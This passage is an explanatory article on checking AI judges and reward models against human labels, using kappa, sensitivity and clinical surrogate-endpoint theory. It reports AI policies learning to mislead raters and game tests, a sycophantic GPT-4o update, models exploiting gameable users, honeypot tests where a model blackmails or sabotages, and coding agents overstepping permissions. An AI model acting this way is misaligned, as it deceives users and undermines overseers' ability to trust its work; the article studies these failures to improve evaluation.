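Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. On the reading task, the trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote less readable code that passed the raters' tests but failed others.

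Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they watched how raters worked. The raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, and the judge was built to accept any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Its verdicts correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters. The full set of tests, which defined correctness, correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. A developer who chose between these two judges by their agreement with the raters would therefore have chosen the two-test judge, which was the worse measure of correctness.

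Using approval as the outcome might not have exposed the mistake. When the researchers trained policies directly on correctness, the policies gave more correct answers, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this training did not improve the explanations, and many raters said they were unsure.

The reading results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The policy saw only the beginning, which in 86–88% of examples was not enough to determine the answer. With so little of the text, a policy can learn to be persuasive but not to be right. They reran the general reward model version with the full text, a newer language model and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the judge's score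 rose with it.

This rerun does not fully identify the cause. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the missing text problem but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the judge's score rose. The newer model or the reasoning step may explain part of the difference. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend the setup as realistic, arguing that many companies shorten their training texts and that human raters rarely have time to read long sources.

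The programming results seem more reliable. Some problem descriptions were also cut short, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. They also generally accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The experiment is good evidence that approval and correctness can differ when raters check only part of the work, but poor evidence of how often this happens in well-designed training.

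### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

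Before the release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, including most of those that tested its behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in OpenAI's A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare the results using ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

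The rollout finished on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

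OpenAI's A/B test measured the trained policy directly, with real users and no judge. It still missed the problem because the outcome it measured was user approval. The company said in its first statement (quoted in Willison, 2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Experiments with people have since found the same conflict between approval and other outcomes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic replies about a personal conflict rated the replies 0.38 points higher for quality and were 0.51 points more willing to use the model again. But they were 0.53 points less willing to repair the conflict and 1.08 points more convinced that they were right. A developer who measured only the first two outcomes would count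 sycophancy as an improvement. The willingness measures are stated intentions, though, and in some conflicts the user is right.

### Judges that imitate easily pleased users

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied this conflict with simulated users. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three environments where the model acted as a therapist, advised people considering a harmful habit, or discussed politics. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they would reward a reply that told them what they wanted to hear. One such user wanted to drink and was looking for a justification.

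The reward judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, predicted how satisfied each user would be, and the policies trained on its scores. A separate evaluation judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rated how strongly a reply encouraged harmful behaviour or, in the political environment, how far it sided with the user. Its ratings did not affect training.

Only the evaluation judge has been compared with humans. Three annotators, all co-authors of the paper, rated 150 replies without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's ranking correlated at 0.83 on average with the annotators' ratings, about the same as one annotator's with the others'. However, the judge rated replies in the two advice environments as less harmful than the annotators did. On a five-point scale, its average for advice about harmful habits was 2.5, while the annotators' was 3.3. The judge is therefore more reliable for comparing policies than for deciding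 whether a policy is safe.

The researchers checked the reward judge only against another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the study cannot show how judge-human agreement affects training. The two models' scores were within one point of each other on just 12% of replies. Still, the study shows why high agreement might not help. The reward judge's task was to predict what users would like. A judge that predicted this perfectly would reward the drinker's excuse whenever the drinker liked it, and the policy could still learn to encourage drinking.

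In the therapy environment, larger models earned high rewards with less harmful replies, and the correlation between model size and harmful exploitation was −0.84. In the other two environments, larger models exploited gameable users more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues then made the advice environment more like the therapy one by telling the model that it was a therapist and removing hints from the users' writing style. This shifted the relationship between size and exploitation towards the one seen in therapy. So a result from one set of prompts can reverse on a similar set.

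Tests before training did little to predict which models would become harmful. Most of the safety benchmarks the researchers examined did not predict this, though a sycophancy benchmark did in the advice environment (correlation −0.87, where a higher score means less sycophancy). The starting models' own replies did not reliably predict it either. Three of the Qwen models treated gameable and other users the same at first, but diverged considerably during training.

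### Audits outside the training distribution

An audit can test for behaviour that ordinary users would rarely see or vote on. Researchers at Anthropic use "honeypots", fictional scenarios in which a model can do something unethical to achieve its goal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce how often Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in these scenarios, for example by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

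The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with the preference model that Anthropic used as a judge in RLHF worked even less well. The researchers believe this judge was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such situations. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

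Training on honeypots almost eliminated misbehaviour on the honeypot measure, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on a dataset in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas. This improved the honeypot results as much, using 3 million tokens of text instead of 85 million, and the model did better on the broader audit. Someone who measured only the honeypot results would have seen no difference between the two kinds of training.

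A test that resembles the training data can therefore become a proxy for the behaviour it once measured. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give another reason to look beyond such tests. They trained models on documents about different specifications of good behaviour, then gave them identical alignment training, and found that the models could still generalise to different values. Agreement between two models on familiar prompts is weak evidence that they will agree on other prompts.

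Audits cover a finite number of scenarios, and a model might misbehave in one that nobody has thought of. Kutasov and colleagues say that a rate of 0% on their evaluations does not guarantee safety. These audits also do not measure whether a model is useful, so a policy that refused every request would do well on many of them. When a language model scores the results, it is another judge that someone has to validate.

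### The case for human preference

Some developers would object that this treats approval as a stand-in for something better when, for many products, approval is the goal. If someone asks for a birthday poem or a friendlier version of an email, their preference fully captures the quality of the result. Replacing it with an auditor's preference would make the product worse and could be paternalistic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit all of them. A default based on an auditor's idea of good behaviour would have the same limitation.

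The alternatives also depend on human judgement. Alignment has no outcome that everyone accepts, whereas blood pressure readings can be tested by whether they predict strokes. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, the "correct" answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so the experiment compared hurried human judgements with careful ones rather than with a separate source of truth. Honesty is also hard to judge. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify evasive or misleading language, agreement was barely above chance (0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement).

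This is a good argument for using informed preference, but a much weaker one for using the votes that developers usually collect. A person can judge a poem by reading it, but someone buying a television can't tell from a friendly reply whether the assistant has invented a feature. Few customers would approve of being misled once they found out. The endpoint is then their later, informed preference, and the rating they gave at the time is a surrogate for it.

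Researchers can measure something closer to informed preference. *RLHS* (2025) describes a training method in which evaluators see a simulation of what would happen next before they rate an assistant's advice. In simulations and experiments with people, this method left users better off than training on immediate ratings did, and kept their satisfaction high. Approval and welfare need not conflict if people see enough of the consequences before they give their approval, though a simulation can omit consequences that matter.

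The same voters can also be a better or worse endpoint depending on what information a developer shows them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the user believes it is right. The AI in that experiment was right half the time. False trust was lowest when people saw both the strengths and the weaknesses of an answer, and much higher with some one-sided explanations.

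Preference is a reasonable true endpoint when people can see everything they care about at the moment they vote. For factual claims, code and advice with delayed effects, developers need to measure the outcome directly or ask people for their preference after they have checked the facts or lived with the result. Professionals' preferences can also be a poor guide to outcomes. In a health study that Raman and colleagues describe, health workers liked the notes that a language model helped produce and reconsidered their decisions because of them, but they did not get better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

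### Writing down the endpoint

Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers publish a short card listing their assumptions, such as who wrote the questions and who makes the final decision, so users can check which ones hold in their own setting. A developer can do the same for a judge by completing this sentence before training: "Compared with judge A, training on judge B will improve [outcome] on [population of prompts] over [time horizon], as measured by [assessor]."

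If several outcomes matter, each needs its own sentence. Averaging them could hide a serious harm if another outcome improved by more, as averaging cholesterol and survival might have done for the drug torcetrapib. The example below is for a shopping assistant.

| Field | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A behaviour or consequence that someone can observe without using the training judge | The share of conversations in which the assistant claims a feature that the product lacks or that it has no information about |
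| Population of prompts | Whose requests count, and which difficult cases to include | Customers' real questions, with extra cases where the product data is missing or disappointing |
| Time horizon | When to measure the outcome, and for how long | At the end of the conversation, and again after 30 days to count returns |
| Who measures it | The assessors, what they can see, and how much time they have | Staff with the full product records and no time limit, who do not know which judge trained the assistant |

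## Measuring agreement and reading the figure

Once the developer has written down the outcome, they can check the judge against human labels. The result is usually a single percentage, such as 86%. A good judge and a nearly useless one can both score 86%, depending on how common each label is and how often people agree with each other.

### Agreement by chance

Some agreement would occur even if the judge ignored what it was reading. Suppose people accept 90% of a shopping assistant's replies and a judge accepts 90% at random. Both accept 81% of the replies (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1%, so they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, measures how far the judge gets beyond this:

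$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the people use each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In every row of the table below, the judge and the people disagree on 14 of 100 replies, seven in each direction.

| Replies that each side accepts | Both accept | Both reject | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
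|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43 | 43 | 86% | 50% | 0.72 |
| 75 | 68 | 18 | 86% | 62.5% | 0.63 |
| 90 | 83 | 3 | 86% | 82% | 0.22 |
| 93 | 86 | 0 | 86% | 87% | −0.08 |

In the last row, the judge catches none of the seven bad replies. A judge that accepted every reply would do better, with 93% agreement and a kappa of 0.

The same thing happens with real judges. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. For each of 100 research goals, three experts compared the trained model's plan with one from the model before training. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts' majority preference 75.3% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. Gemini preferred the trained model more often (80% of the time on the full test set, against 62% for GPT-5). Since the experts also usually preferred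 the trained model, more of Gemini's agreement could arise by chance. Claude-4-Sonnet agreed with the experts only 50.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08. The margins of error were 9 to 11 points, so the study shows that Claude agreed with the experts less than the other two did, but not that GPT-5 agreed more than Gemini.

Kappa can also make a judge look worse than it is when one label is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) is a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 for tampering with the environment and −0.02 for exhausting resources. Those last two were so rare that a few disagreements pushed kappa below zero despite high raw agreement. With so few violations in the sample, a kappa this low can't show whether the judge is bad, so the developer needs to label more of them.

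*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 reached its 85% agreement with experts. The judges agreed with the human labels in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa's correction for chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The agreement figures leave out pairs that people called a tie, but the kappas may include them, in which case mistakes on ties would lower a judge's kappa without affecting its agreement.

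The judges' ranking also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but ranked 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels are based on whether an answer is correct rather than which answer people prefer. Its agreement with the labels fell from 84% to 66%.

### How far people agree

Developers often compare a judge's agreement with humans to the rate at which two people agree. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, such as flattering users or hiding that they are AI. Six annotators labelled whether each of 90 replies broke a given rule, with two annotators per reply. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them in 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with one another on 88.9% of the replies (kappa 0.76). With only 90 replies, each percentage is uncertain by about five to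 seven points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

A second study used 180 replies, 20 for each of nine rules. The judge agreed with the annotators in 82.2% of comparisons (kappa 0.65), while the annotators agreed with each other in 86.7% (kappa 0.73). On fabricated personal information, the judge did as well as a person. On flattery, the annotators agreed with each other on 90% of replies, but the judge agreed with them on only 70%. Twenty replies is a small sample, though the two other judges that Huang and colleagues tested did even worse on flattery, at 65% each. A policy trained with such a judge might learn to flatter people, and this would be hard to predict from the overall agreement figure.

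Agreement between two people is a useful comparison, but it isn't an upper limit. Both people make mistakes, so they agree less often with each other than either would with a judge that made none. *TripScore* (2025), which concerns travel plans, assumes that each annotator gives the right label with probability $a$ and spreads any errors evenly over the other labels. With $K$ possible labels, two annotators then agree with probability

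$$A = a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{K-1}$$

With three labels, the annotators agreed 71.7% of the time, which gives $a$ = 83.9%. A perfect judge would therefore agree with an annotator about 84% of the time. *EUDAIMONIA* used two labels and had agreement of 88.9%, for which the same formula gives a maximum of about 94%.

The calculation assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If most of them take a confident tone for knowledge, a judge that does the same will agree with them more often than an accurate judge would. Wen and colleagues' two-test judge had this advantage because it copied the checks that hurried raters made.

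A judge's agreement with humans means little when the humans barely agree with each other. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human readers who classified scientific questions reached a kappa of only 0.17. Every language model agreed with the expert reader at least that well, but none reached reliable agreement with a human reader. The paper proposes using fewer labels with clearer criteria, and measuring agreement between people before scoring any judge against them.

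### The same reference for judges and people

Many studies compare the judge with the average of several people's ratings, but compare people with one another in pairs. The average is an easier target because individual errors partly cancel out. If a judge's scores correlate at $r$ with each person's ratings, and two people's ratings correlate at $r_{HH}$, the judge's correlation with the average of $k$ people is

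$$r_{\text{mean}} = r\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r_{HH}}}$$

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. When judges rated how well answers met a task's requirements, their scores correlated at 0.418 with a single person's ratings, while two people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.474. The same judge scores correlated at 0.519 with the average of three people's ratings, exactly as the formula predicts, which makes the judges seem better than people.

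A fair comparison holds out one human rater and scores both that rater and the judge against the average of the others. Mukherjee and colleagues did this with three raters per answer. The held-out rater again correlated better with the other two, at about 0.55, compared with about 0.49 for the judges.

Other recent studies also measure agreement with combined human ratings, which can make a judge's agreement look misleadingly high. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a judge of generated images had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.58 with each of four annotators, but 0.73 with their majority verdict. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) reports that 93.4% of an automatic system's ratings of scientific figures were within one point of the average human rating, while only 71.5% of pairs of human ratings were that close. The paper warns against treating this as superhuman performance.

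The choice of reference can also make a judge look much worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. The first measure is more lenient because the judge can match any one of several experts.

### When judges agree with one another

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether a judge can be checked against other language models instead of human labels, which are expensive. Three people and five language models rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlations between pairs of raters.

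| Quality rated | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge-person as a share of person-person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |

Task quality concerned requirements that a rater could check, and Mukherjee and colleagues class the other two as subjective. On those two, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but agreement between judges and people was only 58% to 66% of the agreement among people. The judges seem to share a standard that differs from the human one.

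On task quality, the average of two judges was enough to match a held-out person. On the subjective qualities, even the average of all five fell short, and extrapolation suggests that any number of similar judges would too. The study has only one checkable quality, and the gap varied widely by language, from large in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu. Still, the results are a good reason not to accept agreement with another model as a replacement for human labels. Eshuijs and colleagues had only that kind of agreement for their reward judge.

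### Four claims about a judge

Suppose a judge agrees with people as often as they agree with one another, on a fair comparison and with a good kappa. Schultzberg separates four claims a developer might then want to make. The table adapts them to a policy trained on a judge.

| Level | Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge labels individual outputs as people do | Judge and human labels for the same outputs |
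| Cross-system | The judge ranks different models as people do | Judge scores and human ratings for several models |
| Unit | Within one training comparison, the judge's score carries the whole effect of training on each output's outcome | The score and the true outcome for the same outputs |
| Trial | Across many training comparisons, differences in the judge's score predict differences in the true outcome | Both differences for each of many comparisons |

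Judge-human agreement supports only the first claim. It is an average over outputs, so it can be high even if most of the judge's errors favour one model, which would distort a ranking of models. It also does not measure whether the judge was right for reasons that will hold on other outputs.

Two judges can rank models similarly even when they often disagree about individual outputs. In *EUDAIMONIA*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on only 74.3% of replies, but their rankings of 26 models and three variants had a correlation of 0.96. The models broke between about 14% and 68% of the rules, and such large differences are easy to detect. Two copies of the same policy trained on different judges would probably differ much less, so a judge's ability to rank very different models is weak evidence that it can detect a two-point improvement.

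The last two claims involve the true endpoint, such as whether a customer later returns a product because the assistant invented a feature. An agreement study does not measure that outcome, and it does not compare training methods, so there is no treatment effect to predict.

### How judge errors distort a comparison

Even if the true endpoint is simply the share of outputs that careful people would accept, a judge with high agreement can get the direction of a change wrong. This depends on two kinds of accuracy. Sensitivity ($Se$) is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity ($Sp$) is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If a policy's true pass rate is $p$, the judge reports

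$$\tilde p = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p)$$

The first term counts good outputs that pass, and the second counts bad outputs that pass by mistake. Now take an old policy with true pass rate $p_0$ and a new one with $p_1$. If the judge is equally accurate on both, subtracting one equation from the other leaves

$$\tilde p_1 - \tilde p_0 = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_1 - p_0)$$

The difference measured by the judge is the true difference multiplied by $Se + Sp - 1$, so it is smaller but has the same direction, provided that $Se + Sp$ is above 1. This factor equals kappa when the judge and the people accept the same share of outputs, as in the first table of this section. A true gain of 10 points would appear as 7.2 points in the first row and 2.2 in the third, even though the judge's agreement is 86% in both.

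Schultzberg gives an example of what happens when the judge's accuracy differs between the policies. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the new policy is truly 2 points better. In the third column below, the judge is 3 points less sensitive to the new policy's outputs, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar.

| | Old policy | New policy, same accuracy | New policy, lower sensitivity |
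|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 63% | 65% | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Pass rate the judge reports | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Change the judge reports | | +1.70 points | −0.25 points |
| Agreement with human labels | 91.9% | 91.8% | 89.8% |

A real improvement now looks like a slight decline. Agreement is still about 90%, which most developers would consider excellent, and it has fallen by only two points. In general, the judge reports

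$$\tilde p_1 - \tilde p_0 = (Se_0 + Sp_0 - 1)(p_1 - p_0) + (Se_1 - Se_0)\,p_1 - (Sp_1 - Sp_0)(1-p_1)$$

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the judge's accuracy on the old and new policies. The last two terms do not shrink as the number of prompts grows, so a larger test only makes the wrong answer more precise. If the developer knows only that sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most three points, a reported change of −0.25 is compatible with any true change from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

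The error can also make the new policy look better than it is. Suppose its true pass rate stays at 65%, but it has learned to write bad answers that the judge passes, so the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 90%. The measured pass rate then rises by 1.75 points. This is a particular risk when the same judge is used to train the new policy and to measure it.

### A real case of unequal accuracy

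Goel and colleagues also had experts check whether each plan met a list of requirements, and they report how accurately three judges made the same checks on the old and new models' plans. The experts found that the old model's plans met 73.8% of the requirements and the new model's met 79.8%, a gain of 6.0 points. Putting these figures and the judges' accuracy into the equations above gives the following approximate results.

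| Judge | Sensitivity, old → new | Specificity, old → new | Gain with the old model's accuracy throughout | Gain with each model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 31.2% → 34.1% | 97.7% → 96.2% | 1.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.4% → 45.5% | 90.7% → 89.2% | 2.4 points | −0.4 points |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 22.1% → 29.3% | 97.7% → 95.0% | 1.2 points | 7.5 points |

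Gemini had the highest agreement with the experts on these items, 58.5% for the old model and 52.6% for the new one, but it is the only judge whose scores would not have shown the improvement. GPT-5, whose agreement was just under 40%, would have shown a gain larger than the real one. For each of the three judges, the change in its accuracy from the old model to the new one shifts the measured gain by more than the entire gain it would have shown with equal accuracy on both.

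These numbers are rough. The study covers 100 research goals, so some of the changes in accuracy may be due to chance. The accuracy figures also use the experts' majority verdict, while the pass rates average over individual experts. The experts were lenient, accepting items that a plan addressed imperfectly, which explains part of the judges' low sensitivity. Even so, the example shows that differences of a few points between policies occur, and that overall agreement predicts them poorly.

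### Labelling outputs from both policies

The remedy is to measure agreement separately on outputs from the old and new policies, and to report sensitivity and specificity for each. The annotators should not know which policy wrote an output. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, for example, annotators labelled 168 images from eight versions of an experiment without knowing which version produced each one. The judge was slightly stricter than the average annotator, but its bias did not differ detectably between versions, so the bias should largely cancel when versions are compared. However, with only 21 images per version, the check could have missed moderate differences.

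Separate measurements also allow the developer to correct the judge's pass rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for screening tests in 1978, which solves the earlier equation for the true pass rate:

$$p = \frac{\tilde p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For the new policy, where sensitivity is lower, the correction gives (0.583 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.95 − 1) = 65%, which is the correct value. If the developer reuses the old policy's sensitivity of 90%, the result is 62.7%, and the corrected comparison shows a decline of 0.3 points, a slightly larger error than without the correction.

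In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this problem with real models. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For one judge, $Se + Sp - 1$ was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's; for the other, it was 0.18 and 0.53. Using the same accuracy figures for both models could reverse the sign of the comparison while giving a narrow confidence interval. On mathematics questions, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance. Fiedler recommends checking each model separately before sharing figures between them.

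Detecting a small true gain takes many labels. If sensitivity is near 90% and the pass rate is near 65%, estimating the difference in sensitivity to within three points takes roughly 1,200 labelled outputs from each policy. By comparison, Yue and colleagues checked their judge on 100 trajectories. The developer could also use the same labels to compare the policies without the judge, to within about 3.8 points. Adding unlimited judge verdicts, corrected separately for each policy, would narrow this to about 2.6 points, which is still too coarse to confirm a gain of 2 points.

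A developer who is still choosing a judge cannot carry out the full check, because the new policy's outputs do not exist until it has trained. A short pilot run can supply some early outputs to label. If the judge's accuracy on these already differs from its accuracy on the old policy's outputs, the original agreement figure is a poor basis for a longer run.

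## Testing the surrogate within one training comparison

Once the developer has human labels for outputs from both policies, those labels can also test a stronger claim than agreement: that the judge's verdict on each output carries the whole effect of training on that output's quality. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed the first formal criteria for this kind of claim. They use three variables for every output:

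- $Z$ is the treatment, here the judge used in training.
- $S$ is the judge's verdict on the output, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
- $T$ is the true endpoint, 1 if careful human assessors find the output sound and 0 if they do not.

In a comparison of two judges, $Z$ is 0 for the policy trained on judge A and 1 for the policy trained on judge B. In the simpler, invented example below, a policy answers 1,000 questions before training on a judge ($Z=0$) and the same questions afterwards ($Z=1$), and that judge gives the verdicts both times.

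| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge passes | 600 | 800 |
| Sound answers among these | 540 (90%) | 520 (65%) |
| Answers the judge fails | 400 | 200 |
| Sound answers among these | 80 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| All sound answers | 620 (62%) | 560 (56%) |
| Agreement between verdicts and labels | 86% | 68% |

Before training, the judge agrees well with the labels, matching them on 86% of answers with a kappa of 0.71. Training raises the pass rate by 20 points, but the share of sound answers falls by 6 points. The verdicts are still informative, since in both columns a passed answer is much more likely to be sound than a failed one.

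Judge-human agreement cannot serve as $S$ in this test because it has only one value for each judge. No outputs would have the same $S$ but different $Z$, so adjusting for $S$ would remove any effect of training, good or bad. Whether a verdict matches its label does vary between outputs, but the developer needs $T$ to work that out, and the surrogate is supposed to replace $T$.

### Prentice's criteria

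Prentice defined a surrogate by what a statistical test on it would show. If a test for an effect of treatment on $S$ is also a valid test for an effect on $T$, then $S$ is a surrogate for $T$. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write this as

$$f(S\mid Z)=f(S)\iff f(T\mid Z)=f(T)$$

where $f$ is a probability distribution. In words, treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the true endpoint unchanged. The definition does not require the two effects to be the same size, or even to have the same sign. It also applies only to the treatments under comparison. Prentice's example is a person's smoking history, which might stand in for lung cancer when researchers compare educational programmes, but not when they compare drugs meant to prevent the cancer.

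Researchers cannot check the definition directly with a single experiment, because it gives only one pair of test results. Prentice therefore derived criteria that they can check with data from individual patients. Later authors usually list four of these criteria.

| Criterion | In words | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $f(S\mid Z)\neq f(S)$ | Training changes the verdicts | Holds: the pass rate goes from 60% to 80% |
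| $f(T\mid Z)\neq f(T)$ | Training changes soundness | Holds: soundness goes from 62% to 56% |
| $f(T\mid S)\neq f(T)$ | The verdict predicts soundness | Holds: over both policies, 76% of passed answers are sound and 20% of failed ones |
| $f(T\mid S,Z)=f(T\mid S)$ | Among answers with the same verdict, soundness does not depend on which policy wrote them | Fails: among passed answers, soundness goes from 90% to 65% |

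The last row is the important one, and "capture criterion" is a convenient name for it, since Prentice wanted the surrogate to capture the whole relationship between treatment and outcome. To see why it matters, split the share of sound answers by verdict:

$$P(T=1\mid Z=z)=\sum_{s}P(T=1\mid S=s,Z=z)\,P(S=s\mid Z=z)$$

If the capture criterion holds, the first factor does not depend on $z$. Training can then change soundness only by changing how many answers pass, and the effect on soundness is

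$$\Delta_T=\big[P(T=1\mid S=1)-P(T=1\mid S=0)\big]\,\Delta_S$$

where $\Delta_S$ is the change in the pass rate. A developer who had only the labels from before training would put 90% and 20% into the bracket and predict a gain of 0.7 × 20 = 14 points, for a total of 76% sound answers. The actual figure is 56%. Failed answers are as likely to be sound as before, so the whole shortfall comes from the 800 passes, of which 200 fewer are sound than predicted. A pass has changed its meaning, as a high bone density reading did in women taking fluoride.

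Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet his criteria, because a surrogate must have the same relationship to the true endpoint under every treatment in the comparison. As a partial remedy, he suggested recording more about the surrogate. For example, if cancer recurs in different parts of the body under two treatments, the surrogate could include the type of recurrence as well as whether the cancer recurred.

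The same idea could fix the example. Suppose a second check flags answers that cite nonexistent sources. It flags none of the 600 answers that passed before training and 250 of the 800 that passed afterwards, and only 25 of those 250 are sound. Of the other 550 passing answers, 495 are sound, which is 90%, as before training. With three categories (fail, flagged pass and clean pass), the capture criterion holds again, and the verdicts account for all 560 sound answers. But the developer has to guess which check to add, and if the check becomes part of the training reward, the policy may learn a different way to pass.

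More categories also create a problem. Buyse and Molenberghs show that the four criteria are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the surrogate has two values. In their counterexample, the true outcome occurs in 20% of patients in the lowest category of the surrogate, 50% in the middle one and 80% in the highest, whichever treatment they receive. Treatment moves 20% of all patients from the middle category to the lowest and another 20% from the middle to the highest. This changes the distribution of the surrogate, but the outcome rate is 56% in both groups.

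A judge with the verdicts yes, partial and no, like the one Yue and colleagues used, could therefore meet every criterion that can be checked without knowing the overall effect on $T$, even if training had no effect on soundness. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* makes the general point that the capture criterion ensures that an effect on the true endpoint implies an effect on the surrogate, but not the converse. Developers need the converse because they see the verdicts improve and want to infer that the answers have improved too.

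### The surrogate paradox

The example is a case of the surrogate paradox because training improves the verdicts but makes the answers less sound, even though better verdicts go with sounder answers. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that satisfy several of the formal definitions statisticians had proposed by then. According to the paper, the signs of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and of the surrogate's effect on the outcome do not determine the sign of the treatment's effect on the outcome.

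Their definition requires the surrogate to have a positive effect on the true endpoint, whereas *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* requires only a positive association. The weaker requirement is the relevant one for a judge, because a verdict on a finished answer can be associated with the answer's soundness but cannot affect it.

VanderWeele (2013) described three ways the paradox can arise. Two appeared in the medical failures: treatment may harm the outcome through a path that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate and the outcome may only share a cause. In the third, treatment improves the surrogate in one group of people, but the surrogate affects the outcome in a different group. With a judge, this could happen if most of the new passes were on questions where the judge's verdict has little to do with soundness.

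VanderWeele also gave conditions that exclude the paradox, which *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) restates. Leaving out background characteristics such as the type of question, they require that

- average soundness is at least as high after training as before among answers with the same verdict, and at least as high for passed answers as for failed ones from the same policy
- training does not lower the pass rate.

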